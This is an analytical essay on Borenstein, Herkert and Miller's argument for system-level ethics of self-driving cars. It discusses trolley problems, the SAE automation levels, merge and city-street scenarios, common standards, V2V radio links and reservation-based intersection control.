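# Borenstein, Herkert and Miller on self-driving cars: the case for a system-level engineering ethics

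## The paper and the debate it entered

Self-driving cars are cars in which software does some or all of the driving. By 2017 at least 44 companies were working on them, and their backers argued mainly that they should save lives, because human drivers cause a large share of crashes. Many philosophers had meanwhile taken up the narrower question of what such a car should do when it is about to crash and somebody is bound to get hurt. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, argue that this work on individual cars is necessary but cannot settle by itself whether the cars belong on public roads. They say ethics must also consider the "system level", a phrase they use both for cars meeting other road users in traffic and for the whole industry with its regulators, police, customers and public.

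The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* accepted the article on 6 November 2017 and published it online a week later. The print version followed in April 2019 (volume 25, issue 2, pages 383–398). Borenstein, Herkert and Miller therefore wrote their warnings about testing before a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

Jason Borenstein is a philosopher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where he has directed research ethics programmes for graduate students. He has also been an assistant editor of the journal that published the article, according to an undated biography from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Keith Miller, of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, works on software testing and computer ethics. Joseph Herkert, of North Carolina State University, earned a degree in electrical engineering and a master's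 in creative writing, worked as a poet and bartender, and then spent five and a half years as a consulting engineer in the electric power industry, according to his 2024 career memoir, *Where did you get that made up?* He later earned a doctorate in engineering and policy.

In their short article, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller grant the value of single-car ethics, then work through two imagined traffic scenes. One is a merge on a crowded highway. The other is a city street where two self-driving cars meet pedestrians, a cyclist, a motorcyclist, a driver who is texting and a squirrel. They examine three possible remedies (common technical standards, radio links between cars, and automated control of junctions) and briefly ask whether trains might be a better option. Finally, they apply two of the five "Rules", principles about responsibility for computing systems that Miller and an ad hoc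 committee drew up in 2010.

### Trolley problems on the road

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem, a thought experiment, in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can steer it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. Most people think steering is acceptable. In another version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is unacceptable, even though it also kills one person to save five. The puzzle is to find a principle that explains the difference.

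A car maker has to write the software long before a crash, whereas a bystander at a switch decides on the spot. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, described a simple example, the tunnel problem, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a narrow mountain road, about to enter a tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you.

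Millar was concerned more with who should decide the case than with what the right answer was. He thought it had no correct solution that a designer could install in every car. He argued that it amounts to an end-of-life decision for the person inside. In medicine, it is settled practice that patients make such decisions themselves, such as whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, and a doctor who overrides them is guilty of paternalism. Millar thought a designer who fixes the outcome in advance is paternalistic towards the passenger in the same way. He proposed giving owners a say only in the serious choices, much as doctors seek explicit consent only where the stakes warrant it.

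The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, while a passenger who chooses to drive on kills the child. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Borenstein and colleagues cite, took the opposite position in 2017 and defended one mandatory ethics setting for all cars.

Other researchers surveyed people. The best-known of these studies, which Borenstein and colleagues also cite, is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which appeared in *Science* in 2016. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. After the researchers dropped those who failed a simple attention check, typically about a tenth, the samples ranged from 182 to 451 people.

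In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian. Respondents still thought sacrificing passengers to save more people was more moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them, though they held this view less firmly.

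People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of one. The third survey asked them how likely they were, on a scale of 1 to 100, to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a relative to keep deaths down. The median answer was 19. For a car that protected its passengers at all costs it was 50, so even that car drew only moderate interest. A fourth survey gave people 100 points to divide among different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

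Economists would recognise this as a social dilemma, because everyone wants other people to own the self-sacrificing car. Regulation is the usual remedy, so Bonnefon and colleagues asked about that too. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for a car without such a rule and 21 for a car subject to it. They concluded that a law forcing cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths overall, because it would put people off a technology that prevents crashes of every kind.

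The survey respondents were not a representative sample of Americans, they were rating cars that nobody could buy, and the scenarios specified exactly who would die, information that no real driver or sensor has in advance. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that they were measuring opinion at the very start of a new public issue. The gap between approving of these cars and being willing to buy one recurs in several differently worded surveys, so it probably reflects real attitudes in 2015, but it is much less clear whether it predicts sales.

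Borenstein and colleagues mention the study in passing, as an attempt to find out whether ethical theory can determine how a car should behave in a crash. This undersells the study a little, because its main result concerns a market and a regulator. It shows that a question about one car in one tunnel can lead to a problem about everybody's cars.

### The SAE levels

"Self-driving" covers a wide range of machines, which Borenstein, Herkert and Miller sort using a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014. They used the September 2016 edition; the 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, keeps the same six levels. The descriptions below are simplified, and those for Levels 3 to 5 follow *Levels of Automation*, a guide from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

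| Level | SAE's name | Who does the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human does all of it |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The system either steers or controls speed; the human does the rest |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives; the human must be available to take over on request |
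| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives within limited areas or conditions and needs no human driver there |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives on all roads and in all conditions |

The large step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the human to the system. Borenstein and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. Their table has the automated system monitoring the surroundings from Level 3 upwards, but in their text they write that a human driver "must supervise" a Level 3 car. By contrast, the Queensland Government's official guidance, *Journey to driverless cars*, tells motorists that they are not driving when a feature at Level 3 or above is engaged, even if they are in the driver's seat, although a Level 3 feature may prompt them to take over. The difference matters for blame. A driver who was reading when the car went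 wrong has failed in her duty if she was meant to supervise, but may have done nothing wrong if she only had to take over when prompted.

Strictly, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next. It also describes the role the designers expect the human to play, regardless of what the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller regularly speak of a "Level 2–3 car", which is imprecise by this standard but does little harm to their argument.

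Borenstein, Herkert and Miller limit themselves mainly to Levels 3 to 5 and privately owned cars. They mention self-driving taxis and trucks and allow that much of what they say would apply to other road vehicles, but they don't pursue the point. This was a natural choice in 2017, since most readers would have pictured private cars.

The driverless cars now on the road are largely robotaxis, which companies own and run as fleets. Božović explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026) that Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 and that Level 5 remains out of reach. Private cars have moved more slowly. According to Huang's *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (2026), car makers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems, which imitate Level 3 performance. "Level 2+" is an industry label and is not on SAE's scale. Hyundai is launching Level 4 robotaxis in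 the United States, but its "Level 2++" personal cars are not due until 2028, The Korea Daily reports in *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026). The privately owned car at Level 4 or 5, which is a large part of what Borenstein, Herkert and Miller wrote about, is therefore still mostly hypothetical nine years later.

### Microethics and macroethics

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to the public, their employers and one another. According to *Investigating Professional Responsibility*, scholars in the United States began writing about professional ethics in the late 1960s and 1970s. Engineering ethics grew into its own academic subfield over the next few decades. Much of its material consists of professional codes, which put public safety, health and welfare first, and cases about individuals, such as an engineer who reports a fault and loses her job.

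Some writers thought this focus too narrow. The political philosopher Langdon Winner complained that engineering ethics dwelt on individual dilemmas and neglected the larger choices a society makes about its technology. The ethicist John Ladd made a similar criticism, and Herkert became known for two terms he took from an essay by Ladd, microethics and macroethics. He presented them in *Future directions in engineering ethics research* (2001), which appeared in the journal that later published the self-driving car article. Microethics deals with individual engineers and relations inside the profession, while macroethics deals with the profession's collective responsibility to society and with society's own decisions about technology. *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) lists bribes and gifts as an example of microethics and sustainable development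 as an example of macroethics.

Herkert saw better examples in his own career. At the consulting firms where he worked, colleagues ignored surveying errors, kept quiet about mistakes in building substations, and fudged cost estimates to win business. Those are microethical failures, and an honest engineer could have refused to take part. He also attended a short course on nuclear power whose final lecture, on "public acceptance", portrayed every opponent of the technology as a dupe. No single engineer's honesty would have fixed that, because the question was how a profession should deal with a public that disagrees with it.

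Herkert hoped that professional societies could connect the two, but their record was mixed. In 1996 the IEEE, the large society for electrical engineers, set up an ethics hotline to advise members, but its executive committee suspended it the next year. Engineering societies found it easier to issue statements on sustainable development. Herkert suggested that joint positions of this kind let many societies act together and help offset corporate influence. The philosopher Michael Davis, whom Herkert counts as a friend and one of his harshest critics, attacked the distinction in a 2010 article.

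Reading the self-driving car article as macroethics, and the trolley problem as microethics, is a natural interpretation, but it is not one the article states. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller use neither term in it, do not cite Herkert's papers on the subject, and write that systems engineering inspired their approach at least as much as any ethical theory did. There is decent support for the interpretation elsewhere. Their June 2017 article, *Self-Driving Cars*, mentions "macroethical factors" and cites Herkert's 2001 paper. Borenstein and Miller also taught a session, which NSPE advertised, on the "micro-level" and "macro-level" issues of self-driving cars, with the trolley problem as the example of a smaller-scale issue.

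The distinction between microethics and macroethics still fits the 2017 article imperfectly. Herkert's 2004 list puts health and safety under microethics, and safety is the article's main concern. But an engineer can work carefully on her own self-driving car and still not make it safe, because its safety depends partly on how other companies' vehicles behave. Engineers can therefore fulfil this microethical duty only once macroethical arrangements are in place.

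### After publication

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller soon recommended the article to instructors preparing to teach their set of cases, *Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). In 2020 the three worked together on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in 2022 on automated trucks, buses, trains, ships and "flying taxis".

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller seem to have had a firmer order of priorities than they express in the article, where they call the study of no-win crashes "a vital task". Summing up their joint work in 2024, Herkert wrote that more fundamental safety problems will have to come first. He named software and vehicle testing, sensor reliability, the tight coupling of components, and the behaviour of drivers and passengers.

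## The argument for looking beyond the single car

Borenstein and colleagues use "system level" narrowly to mean two or more self-driving cars interacting with each other and with everything else on the road, and broadly to mean the whole self-driving car enterprise and the institutions and public it deals with. They use traffic to show how system-level thinking differs from thinking about one car. Traffic is an obstacle to someone designing a single car, but someone studying traffic itself sees features that belong to the group, such as a jam.

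They do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. We need ethical analysis of how a single self-driving car behaves.
2. Cars of different makes and levels of automation will share the roads with each other and with everybody else.
3. Some harms arise only from the way these cars interact, or from the institutions around them.
4. So analysis of single cars cannot settle by itself whether it is acceptable to use them on public roads.

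This conclusion is fairly modest, because it allows that single-car analysis can be enough to reject a car, though not to approve one. Nobody needs to study traffic to know that a car that often fails to stop for pedestrians should stay off the road. The argument also assumes that whoever makes the decision should consider all the serious harms, which few people would deny. It therefore depends mainly on the claim that some harms arise only from interaction or institutions, which the two traffic scenarios are meant to support.

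### Two cars at a merge

In Scenario One, Car A, a Level 2–3 car such as a Tesla, is travelling on a highway and needs to move onto the off-ramp for the next exit. Car B, a Level 3–4 car like Waymo's, is coming up the on-ramp and needs to move onto the highway. The cars are exactly parallel, so each occupies the space the other needs. Traffic is heavy, and there are vehicles in front of and behind both cars.

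One car has to go first, and somebody has to write the rule for deciding which. Borenstein and colleagues ask whether every car would have to follow it, who would enforce it, and whether it would bind human drivers too. Neither manufacturer can answer these questions alone. Tesla can program its car to yield or go first, but the outcome depends on what Waymo has chosen. The cars may slow down together and stay parallel if both yield, or collide if both try to go first.

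Car A also has a driver, who may intervene, but this only helps if she is watching the road, recognises the problem, has time to react and knows what to do. If the designers instead leave the job to the automated system, the driver has to know this, or she may grab the wheel halfway through a manoeuvre and defeat a safety feature. Either way, Car B's software has to allow for Car A being driven by either the human or the automated system. Borenstein and colleagues do not conclude that humans should be removed from driving, because software has limits and somebody may have to deal with chaotic situations. They ask whether the people in such cars will need special training or a licence.

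A defender of self-driving cars could object that this scenario is unrealistic because Car B has lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and would adjust its speed long before it drew level with Car A. Borenstein and colleagues reply that there may be no room to adjust in dense traffic with human drivers tailgating. They add that the two cars may respond wrongly to each other because different companies designed them, and that Car A's driver remains unpredictable.

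I think this reply is only partly convincing. Congested traffic is usually slow, and a car beside another can often drop back. Ties between machines are also a familiar engineering problem. In some computer networks, each device waits a random interval before trying again, and no central authority decides who goes first. But this works because the devices all follow the same convention, which a human driver who speeds up to close the gap does not. The scenario is better evidence that cars need shared conventions than that they will crash without them. When Borenstein and colleagues turned it into a teaching case in 2018, they stipulated a collision, in one version between cars that could not communicate and in another between cars that could.

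### Normal accidents

Borenstein and colleagues suggest that such standoffs are bound to happen unless both cars are completely automated, perhaps with an outside controller directing them. Even then they expect unanticipated safety problems, based on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that we should expect in a system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see at the time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next, with little slack to absorb it.

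Suppose Car A's driver touches the brake during the merge. Car B's software interprets this as yielding and accelerates. Car A's driver then hands control back to the car's system, which detects a gap ahead and accelerates too. The cars behind are following too closely to stop. The merge goes wrong even though every component has worked as its designers intended, and testing either car alone might never have revealed the problem.

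Perrow's idea gives us reason to expect failures, but we can't use it to predict how many. Ordinary traffic is also complex and tightly coupled, and Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an estimate of 1.35 million road deaths a year worldwide. Self-driving traffic could have normal accidents and still be much safer. Engineers can also loosen the coupling by making each car leave a bigger gap in front, though human drivers may then cut into the gap.

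### A city street

Scenario Two is about people who respond to the cars in this way. Cars A and B are now on the busy city street, perhaps at an intersection, among pedestrians, people on two wheels, the texting driver and the squirrel. Borenstein and colleagues assume that the two self-driving cars communicate quickly and effectively, though they note that this is a lot to assume. The remaining difficulties therefore come from the others on the street.

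Borenstein, Herkert and Miller ask whether drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will exploit the cars' safety features, for example by weaving in and out of self-driving traffic. Someone might also step into the road believing that every self-driving car has a human ready to take over, or expecting one model to behave like another. Human drivers may become enraged at cars that follow the law strictly, and somebody would then have to decide how the cars should respond. Designers are working on partial fixes, such as bicycles that communicate with cars. But these add to the data that a car must process almost instantly, and squirrels and other animals can't all be fitted with transmitters.

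In a sharper example from the 2018 teaching cases, a Level 4 car has a green arrow to turn right but hesitates because a pedestrian without a walk signal is trying to cross. The pedestrian sees the car hesitate and crosses. An ordinary car then hits the stationary self-driving car from behind.

This example supports the claim about interaction better than the merge does, because it doesn't depend on an unlikely coincidence. The self-driving car was right to stop, but its caution encouraged the pedestrian to cross and left the car in the way of the driver behind. Human drivers face similar situations, as Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge. But a pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will stop, and if she learns that a certain kind of car always does, she has less reason to wait. A designer could make the car more assertive, at some risk to pedestrians, or leave it cautious and accept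 that people will take advantage of it. Once there are thousands of such cars, that choice affects everyone who uses the street.

### Whether crash dilemmas still matter

The argument's opening premise is also open to challenge. Borenstein and colleagues include crash dilemmas in the single-car work they consider necessary. But Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that the answer to almost all of these dilemmas is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line.

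Davnall's argument starts with how tyres grip the road. A rolling tyre grips through static friction, which is stronger than the kinetic friction of a sliding tyre. Braking and steering share this limited grip, so a car that swerves in an emergency must either brake less, and hit something at a higher speed, or exceed the limit and skid. One study she cites found that a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and take the impact on its side. At 30 mph, a driver's risk of death is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact.

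Davnall slightly overstates the physics when she says that braking and steering forces simply add up. They act at right angles, so they combine approximately by Pythagoras' theorem. A tyre using 60% of its grip to steer still has about 80% left for braking, rather than the 40% that simple addition would give. A gentle swerve therefore reduces braking less than she implies, and her conclusion must rely more on her other argument, which is about information. Justifying a swerve would require information the car usually won't have: how many people are standing behind the ones it can detect, which way they will jump, and whether the grass verge hides a ditch. I find this persuasive as a general policy, though less so as a claim about every possible crash.

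Davnall limits her solution to crashes that involve only one vehicle. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is tailgating the car, braking as hard as possible might cause a worse crash than driving into the tarpaulin. She thinks a policy of emergency stops is still worth considering in such cases, but admits that her justification is incomplete. Both cars in Scenario One also have vehicles close behind them. If Davnall is right, crash dilemmas deserve less attention than Borenstein and colleagues give them, and many of the remaining hard cases are at the system level in the narrow sense.

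Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases even on the assumption that no car will ever face one. He points out that no gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law describes how the pressure, volume and temperature of real gases are related. Trolley cases are similarly meant to isolate the considerations that make an action right or wrong.

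Some researchers claim that avoiding harm should be a car's main safety goal. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, and the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks it would be permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

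The usual complaint is that real crashes involve uncertainty and trolley cases don't. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which a car should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(a(\omega_i))$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is a way the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out. The term $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability the car assigns to that possibility, and $u$ is the moral value of what would happen if the car did $a$. Trolley cases help only with $u$, but we can't calculate anything without it. Keeling accepts that trolley cases won't work as direct instructions for a car, partly because such instructions assume too much certainty about who would survive.

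This is a good defence of single-car analysis, but it doesn't answer the rest of the argument, because the model has only one decision-maker. At the merge, Car A's confidence that Car B will yield should depend on what Car B's software predicts about Car A, and that prediction depends on what Car A seems likely to do. Even with a perfect account of moral value, Tesla's engineers would not know what Waymo's car was going to do.

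Single-car ethics also covers much more than crashes. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, recommends multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, and applies this to routine driving. He describes a patent in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. The risk on any one trip is tiny, but over millions of miles the policy shifts some crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, without anybody's consent. The line between the two levels of analysis is blurrier than the premises suggest, because an engineer can find the rule by inspecting one car but can see the unfairness only by looking at the whole fleet.

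The premise about mixed traffic has held up best. Robotaxis already share city streets with human drivers. Evans and colleagues expect harm to continue in such traffic, and cite optimistic forecasts that self-driving cars could eventually prevent 90% of crashes. If deaths fell by the same share, about 135,000 people a year would still die.

### Where the system ends

The broad version of the argument predates the 2017 article. In *Expanding the Design Horizon for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Blyth, Mladenović and colleagues (2016) urged engineers to consider the "sociotechnical systems" around the cars, meaning the technology together with the people, institutions and infrastructure it works among. They were mainly interested in social justice. For instance, richer travellers might pay for faster journeys, and spending on roads for self-driving cars might take money from buses, walking and cycling.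 Borenstein and colleagues cite this work and mostly add to the narrow version of the argument, turning a general complaint about neglected social effects into specific questions about who yields to whom.

Holstein, writing with Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Patrizio Pelliccione, took a similar direction in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018). They were harsher about trolley problems, calling this framing of the ethics "grossly misleading", and wanted engineers to examine real design choices, such as fitting a cheap sensor when a better one would reduce errors.

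A sceptic could say that once we start looking at systems, there is no obvious place to stop. Blyth and colleagues move from transport to military drones, the prospect of more wars and the prices paid to local farmers. *Driving in the Dark* extends the wider approach to light pollution. Some of these effects may be real, but no regulator could investigate them all before issuing a permit, and Borenstein and colleagues give no rule for deciding which to leave out. They also produce many more questions than decisions. They answer only one of the six main questions they list after the two scenarios, saying that some people will probably exploit the cars.

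This limits how useful their argument is to someone who has to make a decision. It does not refute them, because they can show that single-car analysis is incomplete even if they do not supply what is missing.

### From questions to decisions

One way to get a decision out of a sprawling system is to fix a list of effects in advance and score them. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, did this with 19 experts from fields including engineering, philosophy, computer science and public policy. They do not cite the 2017 article, but their method, multi-criteria decision analysis, suits its broad sense of "system level". It worked like this:

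1. They drew up 13 harms, such as road deaths and lost driving jobs, and 8 benefits, such as protecting the environment. They revised the list after discussion and a trial survey.
2. They defined four options: no self-driving cars, unregulated self-driving cars, regulated cars that individuals could own, and regulated cars that only commercial fleets could own.
3. The experts scored each harm under each option from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme), and scored the benefits of the three self-driving options in the same way. After seeing the group's results, they scored everything again on a ten-point scale.
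4. Each expert gave every harm and benefit a weight, and the researchers rescaled these so that each person's weights totalled 100%.
5. The researchers multiplied scores by weights and added up the harms and benefits of each option.

In a made-up example, an expert gives road deaths a weight of 10% and scores them 3 with no self-driving cars and 1 with regulated fleets. Road deaths then add 0.3 to the first option's total harm and 0.1 to the second's.

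Regulated fleets came out best, with the most benefit and the least harm, and regulated private ownership was slightly behind. Unregulated cars did worse, although the experts thought they might do as well or better for economic activity. Having no self-driving cars came last.

To use the method, people have to state what they are counting and how much it matters, which makes disagreements easier to locate. But I would not put much trust in this ranking. Most of the experts were also co-authors, and they were scoring futures that nobody had observed. The researchers used today's transport as the baseline and gave it no benefits. One of the eight benefits was "ensuring oversight and accountability", on which a regulated option should beat an unregulated one almost by definition. The method also does not explain what happens at a merge. Somebody has to estimate the crash risk before using it,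 and that estimate depends on how the cars interact.

Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, start from everyday traffic instead. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. They don't think a car can really have it, but they propose training cars to imitate it by copying an idealised version of the typical driver in a particular place. They do not cite Borenstein and colleagues either.

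Gibea and Uszkai take their examples from Bucharest. On one road, three lanes widen to four, and drivers from two of the original lanes want to enter the new one to turn right. No rule gives either group priority. Some drivers regard those coming from the middle lane as queue-jumpers, but using both lanes may help traffic flow, which a car trained to stick to the approved lane would miss. At another junction, drivers heading straight on or left cut across a painted island to reach their lanes, which frees space for those turning right. This breaks the formal rules, but Gibea and Uszkai say local drivers understand the custom and do it without endangering anyone.

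They recognise the danger of treating a common habit as a virtue, and want pedestrians and cyclists to have a say in what the cars learn. Their answer still leaves many of those choices to whoever labels the training data. After a crash, a manufacturer would also have to defend deliberately teaching the car to drive over road markings. Local customs work only among people who know them, and visitors may not.

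The proposal could still help at the merge. A considerate driver in Car A would probably slow down and let Car B in, even without a regulator's protocol. But if both manufacturers had trained their cars on the same considerate driver, both cars would slow down together and remain side by side.

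## Standards, communication between cars and managed intersections

Two cars that keep slowing down side by side need a shared rule, a way to exchange messages, or a controller that decides for both. Borenstein and colleagues examine one of each: common technical standards, radio links between cars, and automated control of junctions. They think all three have significant shortcomings, at least for the foreseeable future.

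### Common standards

A common standard for merging would let Tesla's engineers know what Waymo's car was going to do. Borenstein and colleagues think some uniformity of this kind is probably necessary, but they found little of it in the 15-point checklist that the US Department of Transportation issued in 2016. The checklist includes crashworthiness, cybersecurity, privacy and validation methods. They sorted its items by whether each focuses on the vehicle or on the system around it, and put two items, "detection and response" and "laws and practices", in both categories. In their view, only a few items reflect the fact that self-driving cars will interact with each other and with the institutions around them.

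Borenstein, Herkert and Miller rated the chance of early voluntary standardisation as "vanishingly small" because car companies compete intensely. Even willing companies might find strict uniformity impossible, since their cars differ in weight and brakes.

Borenstein and colleagues give following distance as an example of a rule that somebody would have to set. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A car's braking distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 56 metres, and a heavier one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75. If the heavier car is behind and both brake at the same instant, it needs a gap of at least 19 metres. If the heavier car is in front, almost any gap would do. A single fixed distance would therefore be too short for some pairs of cars or needlessly long for others.

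A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring every car to leave enough room to stop, instead of setting one distance for all cars. Carmakers would still need a common assumption about how hard the car in front might brake, or some cars would leave much longer gaps than others.

The United States still has no federal standard for how an automated system must drive. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on one, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Any such standard has to use objective terms and tests, which will be difficult for something like yielding at a merge. Much of the agency's other recent rule-writing removes obstacles to automated cars. For example, it has proposed exempting cars without manual controls from rules on windscreen wipers. NHTSA has also withdrawn its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme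 for evaluating automated vehicles.

NHTSA collects reports of crashes on the road. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and NHTSA says its dealings with companies about crash reports had prompted seven recalls by July 2026. These reports can reveal a bad interaction between two makes of car, but only after a crash.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. The United States voted in favour, but this did not make the rules US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, under the agreement the United States belongs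 to, each country starts its own process for adopting a regulation and can decline by giving written reasons.

Manufacturers must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They also included general duties, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". But they set no numerical performance requirements and mandated no particular technology, according to a briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

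One clause of the draft forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which nearly addresses Scenario One, the highway merge. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance the UK proposed in April 2026 on what the clause means. A car would not break the rule merely because others had to adjust their speed, for instance when it used an on-ramp. Car B may therefore merge, but the guidance doesn't establish whether Car A or Car B should go first.

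Borenstein and colleagues were largely right about standards. Common rules took almost nine years to arrive, came from governments rather than rival companies, and mostly concern how each manufacturer shows that its own system is safe.

### Radio links between cars

In vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), each car broadcasts short "basic safety messages" and receives those of the cars around it. Each message gives the car's speed, heading and brake status (NHTSA, Federal Register, 2023). According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it also gives the car's location, and the car can send updates up to ten times a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres between updates. The main advantage of radio over cameras and lidar is that it works around corners and in bad weather.

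Sharing data such as speed would help less at the merge, where the two cars can already detect each other. Car B cannot tell from Car A's exact speed whether Car A will give way. To settle who goes first, the cars would have to exchange proposals and follow a rule when the proposals conflict. Borenstein and colleagues ask who would write and enforce these "rules of engagement", who would certify that the link was reliable, and whether the system could force a human-driven car to stop. They also worry that companies would learn each other's secrets and that hackers would gain a new way in.

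The worry about secrets seems minor for basic messages, since a rival can measure a car's speed from the next lane. It would matter more if cars had to share their planned manoeuvres or raw sensor data. Hacking is a more serious worry. In January 2017, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* proposed to require V2V in all new cars and other light vehicles and to standardise the messages. Under one option, each device would have signed its messages digitally, so that a receiver could check that they came from a valid device and that nobody had altered them. Somebody who took over a valid device could still sign a false position, so the proposal also included a system for detecting misbehaviour.

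Borenstein and colleagues do not discuss this proposal, although it answered some of their questions. It is also weak evidence against their pessimism about voluntary standards, because the message contents it proposed largely followed standards that industry had already agreed on, according to the legal alert *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*.

Getting companies to install the radios was harder. If a fraction $p$ of cars have them, the chance that two cars meeting at random both have them is $p^2$. When 10% of cars have radios, the system can help in only 1% of encounters, so the first buyers get almost no benefit. FleetOwner's *Proposed rule would mandate, standardize 'V2V' vehicle-speak* reported that NHTSA feared that, without a mandate, a large enough number of equipped cars "would take many years to develop, if ever".

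NHTSA never adopted the mandate. Most organisations that commented supported it, while most individuals raised concerns such as privacy and cybersecurity. NHTSA had based its requirements on a short-range radio called DSRC, but a newer technology, cellular V2X, had begun to compete with it. In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave 45 of the 75 megahertz in the relevant radio band to unlicensed uses, and told those using the remaining 30 for road communications to switch to the cellular version. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, saying in the Federal Register that it could not reasonably revise it at that time. According to the FCC, the older radios must stop operating on 14 December 2026.

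NHTSA's V2V rule therefore ran into trouble over who would standardise the protocols, one of the more mundane questions that Borenstein and colleagues asked. NHTSA did not give trade secrets or hacking as reasons for abandoning the rule. It mentions no new V2V rule in its July 2026 summary of its work on automated vehicles.

Robotaxis can't depend on V2V in ordinary traffic, because other cars aren't required to have it. They do communicate with their own operators. Waymo, for example, can now tell its cars that an area has lost power. Such links could help two Waymo cars coordinate, but they wouldn't help a Waymo car and a Tesla coordinate at a merge.

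### Reserving a path through a junction

Centralized intersection management would replace traffic lights with a controller that assigns each car a time and a path through the junction. Borenstein and colleagues mention claims that this would be more efficient and let cars travel faster, but do not explain how it would work. The best-known design is a reservation protocol that two computer scientists, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, proposed in 2004. It works roughly like this:

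1. The controller divides the junction into a grid of small squares.
2. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time, speed, size and route.
3. The controller simulates the car's path and works out which squares it will occupy, and when.
4. If those squares are free at those times, the controller reserves them. If not, it refuses, and the car slows down and sends a new request.
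5. No car may enter without a reservation.

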